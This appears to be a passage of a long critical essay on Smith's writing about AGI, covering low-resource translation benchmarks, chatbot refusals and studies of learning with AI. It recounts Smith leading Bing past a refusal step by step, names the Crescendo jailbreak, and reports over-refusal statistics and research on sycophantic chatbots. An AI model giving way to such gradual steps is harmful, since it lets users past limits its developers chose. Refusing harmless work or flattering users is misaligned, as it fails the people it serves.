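This may be the right account of why Shukla adds, but it doesn't affect whether his sums are correct. A pocket calculator gets the same totals without any enjoyment. Smith nearly concedes this when he writes that talking of purely intellectual tasks already means talking of tasks separated from the people who thought of performing them. He says people made such separations long before computers, citing Roman aqueducts among other examples. Defenders of AGI need to show only that machines can perform the separated tasks. A reader commenting on The Hinternet similarly argues that critics can always add some ineffable human ingredient to the definition, but the list of tasks that machines can perform will keep growing.

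### How much of the argument survives

The argument works against the literal definition, because people invent new private words every day and no system will already know all of them. But the definition is ambiguous about whose abilities it refers to. Bergmann and Downie ask of definitions like this one, "which tasks? Which people?" If "a human" means humanity as a whole, then no human being meets the standard either, since even the best living expert on Turkic languages doesn't know what the twins call cows. If it means one capable person, an AGI would need only a comparable range, and the unlimited number of varieties would not make it impossible.

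The argument fails against the weaker definition for a different reason. Premise 4 rules out a system that knows every variety, but not one that could learn any given variety, just as a person could move to any town in France without being able to live in all of them.

Smith is still right that declaring AGI involves choosing which tasks count. Bergmann and Downie report no consensus on the choice, and note that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig think advanced language models are AGI already. The choice need not be arbitrary, because people can give reasons for it, but Smith is right that it reflects a view of which human activities matter. By the end of the first essay, this is his main concern. He says he worries that people underestimate themselves, not that they overestimate machines, and he looks forward to getting a machine's help with Karakalpak grammar.

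### Learning Kalamang from a book

Researchers can test whether AI can learn an unfamiliar language, a question Smith's readers also argued about. One claimed that AI will never learn a language without data from it. Another replied that this assumes what it has to prove, since generalized learning is the whole point of AGI. The tests below are fairer than Smith's 2023 request for Sakha because the models receive material on the language.

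Researchers usually score the translations with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters in the output with those in a reference translation. Let P be the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. The usual score is 100 × 5PR / (4P + R), so P = 0.5 and R = 0.4 give about 42, and a perfect match gives 100. A variant called chrF++ also compares whole words.

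Garrett Tanzer and colleagues created the best-known test in 2023. It uses Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models receive a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of translated sentences. The best models of 2023 scored 44.7 chrF translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

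Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the models were learning any grammar. They criticize the original test for using only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and note that the person may have learned from the test sentences along the way. They then separated the book's translated examples from its explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the text, and gave different parts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are its chrF++ scores:

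| Materials | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The same, without the explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The explanations made no difference to translation into English and slightly improved translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute that improvement to the extra Kalamang words in the explanations. Scores rose steadily with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt.

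The model may still have learned, since children also learn languages from examples, without reading a grammar. But Smith's standard was a linguist who can analyze the structure of a new language, and the results are weaker on that kind of task. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to label each meaningful part of Kalamang words, as linguists do. It got at best 46.1 percent right, when given the translated examples and a description of Kalamang and English by standard grammatical features, such as word order. It got 40.1 percent right when given the whole book.

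Results were similar on puzzles from linguistics olympiads, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 48 percent on a 2019 puzzle, compared with 89 percent for human contestants. Both o1 and Gemini 1.5 are now old models, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do in late 2026.

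More recent work suggests that models can get better at this kind of learning in general. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained two small models to translate using dictionary entries, sample sentences and grammar passages. One method trained the model to reproduce correct translations, while the other had it produce its own translations and rewarded it with their chrF score. They then tested both versions on five languages absent from the training.

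The first method scored higher on the languages used in training, with 60 against 52 for the larger model. On the five new languages it averaged 9, down from 18 before any of this training, while the reward method averaged 27. With the reference materials, the model translated a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold". A version without them produced "Rustam sees and hears the sound", so it evidently hadn't memorized the language.

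This is good evidence for the weaker definition of AGI, because the second method taught a skill that carried over to new languages. The skill is still limited, since an average score of 27 indicates poor translation. Grammar passages again helped least. Removing them lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by 1.5 points, while removing the dictionary lowered it by 8.4. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites earlier findings that models struggle to find the right rule in a grammar and to apply complicated ones.

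All of the Kalamang tests also start after a linguist has done the hardest part, which is to go to the speakers, record them, decide where words begin and end, and write the book. None of them tests the case Smith imagines, in which an AGI encounters a language for the first time, perhaps in a village where nobody has written it down.

### Karakalpak by 2027

Smith's own languages have more written material than Kalamang. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes "almost usable" translations from Chuvash into English by a model with a dictionary and a grammar book. For translation from English into Chuvash, *No One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) reports a chrF++ score of 39.47 for a model that received up to 7,000 similar phrases with their translations. A human linguist would need far fewer phrases to get started.

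AI models handle a small language much better when it is close to a bigger one. Alastruey and colleagues found that models did as well on some languages with fewer than 1,000 translated sentence pairs as on far better documented ones, probably because those languages resemble a major language. Smith treats the gradual shading of one Turkic variety into the next as a difficulty for AI, but it should make his imagined village easier, since a model that can handle Karakalpak and Kazakh can already handle most of what the villagers say.

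Smith wrote that AI would "of course" be likely to analyze and translate a well-written Karakalpak sentence competently by 2027. Before he made this forecast, *Open Language Data Initiative* (2024) had already found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated Karakalpak better than Google Translate, which had to treat the language as Kazakh or Uzbek.

Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues (2025), in *TUMLU*, tested models on school exam questions in eight Turkic languages, most with four possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in Karakalpak, 75.3 percent. It scored 95.6 percent in physics but only 42.2 percent in Karakalpak language and literature, where guessing would give about 25 percent. It could read Karakalpak well enough to answer science questions, but it was weak on the subject closest to what Smith wanted help with.

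Isbarov and colleagues also noticed that models often answered Crimean Tatar questions correctly but in a blend of Crimean Tatar and Turkish, which matches Smith's complaint about ChatGPT's Turkish examples. The researchers couldn't check Karakalpak the same way because the Google tool they used to identify languages didn't support it.

These scores come from 2024 models, and models have improved so much since then that Smith's forecast looks likely to come true. To settle the question, Karakalpak speakers or Turkic linguists would have to grade a current model's explanations of real sentences rather than rely on a multiple-choice exam.

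Smith also predicted that in 2027 AI will not have mastered the emotional resonances that Karakalpak has for one particular five-year-old. He will almost certainly be right, but the girl's teachers and most of her relatives won't have mastered them either.

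## How chatbots affect people, and whether to treat them as minds

In 2023 Smith thought that AI was already dangerous and that science fiction had misled people about the danger. His example in *GPT-4 Is Really Quite Stupid* is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Smith takes HAL to become conscious at the moment it refuses an astronaut's order. He complains that "Singularitarians", people who expect machine intelligence to escape human control, have made everyone think that machines can become our enemies only after such a moment. He thinks machines are already our enemies, because people are losing their freedom to machines "with which one can have no relationship at all".

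### The telephone menu

Smith's first case involves an automated phone system, not a chatbot. After a bank error, he received a mistaken demand from California's tax authority and tried to reach someone who could correct it. The authority's app wouldn't install, so he telephoned, and after a long wait he requested a call back. Three hours later he got an automated call that told him to press a button for the reason for his call. He pressed 2, and the voice said it didn't understand. Having no other option, he kept pressing 2 until the voice said his time was up and said goodbye.

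Smith rates this phone menu as about as intelligent as GPT-4. But the menu failed because it couldn't process a simple answer, which language models do well. A good chatbot with access to his file might have sorted the matter out in five minutes. The tax authority had also decided that no staff would answer the phone, and a caller can be just as stuck with a human clerk who has no power to change anything. Smith's experience is a good example of an institution using a machine to avoid callers, but it is a poor argument against smarter machines.

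### Swords, pistols and guns

The second case, from *My Dinners with GPT-4*, is about what a chatbot will write. Bing refused to compose poems in praise of nuclear weapons, global warming and cigarettes. It readily wrote a poem praising swords, with a line about a blade cutting "through flesh and bone", but then refused to praise guns, saying it couldn't glorify weapons. Smith asked whether it wanted to withdraw the sword poem. It declined, saying the poem celebrated craftsmanship. When he asked for a poem on the craftsmanship of guns, it refused again.

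He then approached guns in small steps. Bing praised the ivory carvings on the handles of old pistols, then the pistols' barrels, their bullets, old pistols as a whole, and finally pistols of any age. The poem about barrels mentions their "power to kill". When Smith went back to "guns", Bing refused again, citing OpenAI's guidelines. It agreed that pistols are guns and apologized for the confusion.

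Fine-tuning probably explains most of this. The developers trained the model on examples of requests to refuse, and "a poem in praise of guns" looks much more like those examples than a request about antique ivory does. The word "guns" was apparently enough to bring the refusal back. Each poem Bing had already written also made another one more likely. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described a method of getting around refusals by gradual steps like these, which they called Crescendo.

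Bing's refusal protected nobody, because it had just written five poems about firearms, and a poem wouldn't have helped anyone shoot accurately. Smith is right that this is a stupid way to restrict speech.

Smith was angrier about the next incident. Bing kept answering him in Mongolian when he had asked for Sakha, and he complained in French, "C'est toujours du mongol! Totalement inacceptable!" A notice appeared warning that the content might violate a content policy. According to Bing, the word *mongol* might have set off a filter because people also use it as an insult. Smith called it "terrifying for the future of free expression" that machines too stupid to know what words mean could suppress them.

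Bing's guess is plausible, but Bing had no access to the filter, and its reply included that caveat. The notice also suppressed very little. Bing still replied to the message, a long argument about the word followed, and Smith published all of it. A filter that deleted such messages, or closed the accounts of people who write about Mongolia, would be a much better example of what he feared.

### Who decides what a chatbot refuses

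The obvious reply to Smith is that refusals like these are design choices, which developers can revise. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues measured the problem with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer.

In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to commit to letting people explore and create without arbitrary restrictions, including on controversial subjects. With GPT-5, it also began training models to consider whether their answer would be harmful, whereas earlier training had focused on whether the request was. This is a sensible remedy for Bing's mistake, because a poem about pistols and a poem about guns are nearly the same output.

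This reply answers the charge that the restrictions are mindless, but if refusals are choices, then a few companies are choosing what hundreds of millions of people can get help to write, and most users have no say in it. A company with excellent software could impose much stricter limits than Bing's, and enforce them without the silly inconsistencies that made Bing's so easy to get around. Smith's complaint would be stronger if he directed it at the companies. In the transcript he tells Bing that it bears responsibility for the filter, "you in particular", and Bing replies that its creators do, which is right if Bing can't think, as Smith holds.

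Smith also misdescribes the people he is arguing against. Many researchers who worry about powerful AI don't think the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger comes from competence, since a machine that effectively pursues the wrong goal is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Smith's "dumb as a box of rocks" was a reasonable joke about Bing, but he attached to it the claim that AI will never "think better" than people do, which needs a defense he doesn't give there. Unthinking restrictions and very capable machines could both be dangerous, so showing that the first is a problem doesn't rule out the second.

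### Baptizing a doubtful creature

After Smith published the transcripts, some readers suggested he treat the chatbot better. The Hinternet's *Cull the Robo-Dogs, Cherish the Dirt-Clods* compares their suggestion to an old theological precaution.

The essay opens with Anatole France's satirical novel *Penguin Island* (1908), in which a near-sighted missionary mistakes a crowd of great auks for pagans and baptizes them all. Theologians then have to decide whether the birds have acquired immortal souls. Leibniz had suggested a way around this sort of problem by 1704, writing that a priest faced with a humanlike infant found in the woods could say, "If you are human, I baptize you." Smith adds that Leibniz would have used the same formula for the "Orang-Outang", a term that in his day could mean almost any real or rumored wild man of the woods.

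The formula lets the priest baptize the creature without knowing whether it is human. If it is, the baptism is valid, and if it isn't, he has said some empty words and done no harm.

Smith's readers wanted him to talk to language models on the hypothesis that the models are truly rational, in the old philosophical sense of having a faculty that sets humans apart from animals and gives them some share in the divine. Their request is more demanding than the one Leibniz made of the priest, because a conversation takes more than one sentence. A user has to decide whether to believe the chatbot, whether to argue with it and whether to take its praise seriously. It's hard to do any of these things conditionally, and getting them wrong can do harm.

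*LLMs, Creativity, and Experience*, an essay on a *Yale Review* discussion of AI, points out that people's preferences shape how chatbots answer, and that people don't always prefer what is good for them. It cites an experimental paper, "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence", which found that models were far more sycophantic than humans when people described their personal conflicts, and that users "preferred and trusted" the flattering answers. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a rational judge has more reason to be impressed by its agreement than someone who thinks of it as a product tuned to please.

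For some people the consequences are worse. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, a conversation with the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, covers cases of delusions connected with chatbot use. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for these cases, not a clinical diagnosis.

Smith quotes a second idea from Leibniz, that the man of the woods, "though hairy, will make himself known". If the creature can reason, it will soon show this, whatever it looks like. This worked as a test because a wild man who began to talk sensibly would not have learned to do so from millions of books. A language model has, so we should expect it to converse fluently and reasonably whether or not it has the faculty Leibniz meant. Solving new problems is better evidence than conversation. By that measure, Bing did badly with the *Hatata*, and the best models of 2026 do very well. But even this is only evidence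 of ability, and Smith's readers were asking about more than ability.

Other precautions are less burdensome than the one they proposed. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, and presented the change as a precaution with little downside in case they could be harmed. This is close to Leibniz's formula. If the model has no welfare to protect, the only consequence is that an abusive user has to open a new chat. The measure doesn't require anyone to pretend that the model is rational or to believe anything it writes.

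The rest of the essay is for subscribers, but a title that begins "Cull the Robo-Dogs" suggests little sympathy for his readers' proposal. The subtitle mentions "the Boundaries of Community" and the "pathetic fallacy", John Ruskin's term for attributing human feelings to nature. If Smith really means that we should cherish a clod of dirt and cull the robot, rationality can't be what qualifies a thing for the community, because a clod is even less able to reason than Bing was.

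### An education in experience

Smith returned to the dangers of AI in 2024 with *A Series of Small Apocalypses*, published in *Liberties* and subtitled "On the Real Threats of AI". It begins with social media, describing how Smith got caught up in an online frenzy the previous summer. He had written a book about how such frenzies happen and closed his Twitter account when he finished it, but he returned to the site under an alias, "almost unconsciously". Like the telephone menu example, this one doesn't depend on a machine that thinks.

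The excerpt Smith published in his newsletter is more hopeful. He calls it a "delicious irony" that the rise of the machines might finally free people from thinking of the human mind as a machine. Education could then be based on experience, which we have no evidence machines can have. He blames the present crisis on "STEM imperialism", by which he means that the humanities increasingly have to justify themselves in terms borrowed from science and engineering.

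The excerpt is short, but the idea seems to be that a school could treat the finished essay as the point of the exercise while only people could write one, but now that a machine can, the school has to ask what a student gets out of writing it. If the answer is the experience of reading a difficult book and slowly working out what to say about it, a machine-written essay would be no substitute, however good.

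That is a good argument about schools, and it doesn't depend on whether machines have experiences, because a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has missed the exercise of writing one in either case.

It's less clear that chatbots will free anyone from the machine metaphor, and they could just as easily make it more convincing. In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". "Stochastic parrot" is a critical term for programs that string words together by probability.

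Smith also concedes that there is no "falsifiable evidence" of experience in human beings, and says that humanistic education has always assumed that they have it. His readers could reply that they were asking him to make the same sort of assumption about Bing, so he would need a reason to make it about humans but not about Bing. He could point out that other people have bodies and nervous systems like his and presumably didn't learn to talk about pain by reading about it, but he doesn't do so in the excerpt.

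At this point Smith still wasn't much impressed with ChatGPT. Its attempts at wit reminded him of a German academic trying to make a joke in English at a conference.

### "We are the ones who are becoming superintelligent"

Less than a year later, Smith's tone was very different in *AI Is Making Us Smarter*. He writes that we are in the middle of the most significant cognitive revolution in our species' history, and compares himself to a janitor in a 1986 television episode who absorbs the contents of the library around him until his brain gives out.

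Smith says people can now learn much more, keep it in their own heads and connect it with everything else they know. He distinguishes this from "prosthetic knowledge", which people have when they can look up a fact on their phones in five seconds. He admits he doesn't know whether others have had the same experience, and his subtitle is "Or Is It Just Me?"

Smith still doesn't think the machines have minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he names as an opponent, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field. Smith says machine superintelligence isn't "coherent in the least" when considered apart from the people using the machines. He thinks the term misnames something real that is happening to those users.

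"Incoherent" is too strong, because we can describe a machine that would beat every human expert at any test, even if nobody ever builds one. Chess programs already do this in one small field. Smith could reply that people choose the tests, and that without human purposes there would be nothing for the machine to be good at. That is a reason to doubt that such a machine would have aims of its own, but we could still meaningfully compare its abilities with ours.

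Smith still had the low opinion of machine minds that he held in 2023, and in the same spring The Hinternet had published his case that AGI is impossible. But he had changed his mind about whether the machines were useful. In 2023 he told Bing that it was no more useful than Wikipedia, and wrote that such technologies "warp" and "impoverish" our lives under a pretense of help. A mindless tool can make people smarter, as books do, but that view is hard to reconcile with the idea of a technology with which one can have no relationship at all. He was also describing the brain as "wetware" that absorbs information, a year after hoping to be rid of the machine metaphor.

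The difference in products must explain part of the change, since Smith was using ChatGPT and DeepSeek in 2025, after two years of rapid improvement. He was also asking for help with things he wanted to learn, whereas in 2023 he had mostly been trying to catch Bing out.

As evidence for his claim about what he retained from his conversations with the two chatbots, Smith offers subscribers well over 500 pages of those exchanges from a single month, which he calls a "partial demonstration". The transcripts show that he used the chatbots a great deal, but not what he retained afterwards. To test that, someone would have to question him later without the chatbot and compare his answers with those he gave after a month of reading books on similar subjects.

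### What students keep when the chatbot is gone

Researchers have run tests of roughly this kind on other people. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, divided nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had only its usual notes and textbooks, one could also use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and one had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers. All of them then took an exam without AI. These are the results compared with the first group:

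| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many students had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answers, but they didn't think they had learned less than the others. This is a problem for Smith because his main evidence is a feeling he "cannot shake".

Adults can make the same mistake. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers complete a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write short essays. After the first session, 15 of the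 18 who had used ChatGPT couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connections between brain regions, but the study was small, and working less hard on one essay doesn't necessarily harm the brain.

The result most favorable to Smith comes from Harvard. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Each of two groups studied at home the topic that the other studied in class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically in less time. Instructors had written the solutions in advance and told the tutor to go through them one step at a time. The students were tested right after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered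 later.

These studies are fairly consistent. People learn little when the chatbot does the work for them, but can learn a lot when it makes them do it themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who asked the assistant about concepts did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code, though the engineers chose how to use it.

Smith probably belongs with the people who ask questions. He is a scholar with decades of reading to connect new facts to, and he was pursuing subjects he cared about. None of these experiments tested anyone much like him, so they don't refute what he says about himself. But they count against the "us" in his title, since plenty of people use chatbots to avoid the work. They also don't support "superintelligent", since even the Harvard students only learned some physics faster than usual.

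The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for Smith. A mathematician and a model together proved what nobody had managed to prove in 167 years, which fits his picture of people and machines sharing in a superintelligence. But mathematicians could use the theorem before they understood why it is true, which is much closer to prosthetic knowledge than to the revolution inside people's heads that he describes.

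### "My meat-self"

The Hinternet's *Masthead* calls the newsletter "a fictional publication, read exclusively by fictional characters", so its comic pieces are a poor guide to Smith's opinions. Still, the newsletter's mock review of ChatGPT-5 reads like a parody of the essay on getting smarter, which appeared about two months earlier.

The narrator and the program gradually become one person. He asks it for a childhood memory too obscure to be on the internet, and it gives him one about a cartoon bear on the back of a cereal box. "I remember that," he says. He has it produce a recording of the two of them singing and playing guitar badly, and marvels that he could never have done it alone, since he doesn't know how to hold a guitar. The program suggests that they make "a good self".

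In June, Smith had claimed that the learning ends up inside the user, but this user hasn't learned anything. He still can't play the guitar, and he may now remember something that never happened to him. Earlier in the piece, a photograph of the singer Shaun Cassidy from around 1978 reminded him of a world that was real and is now gone. When he finally asks the program whether there is anything it can't do, it replies that it can't save him from the feeling the photograph gave him.
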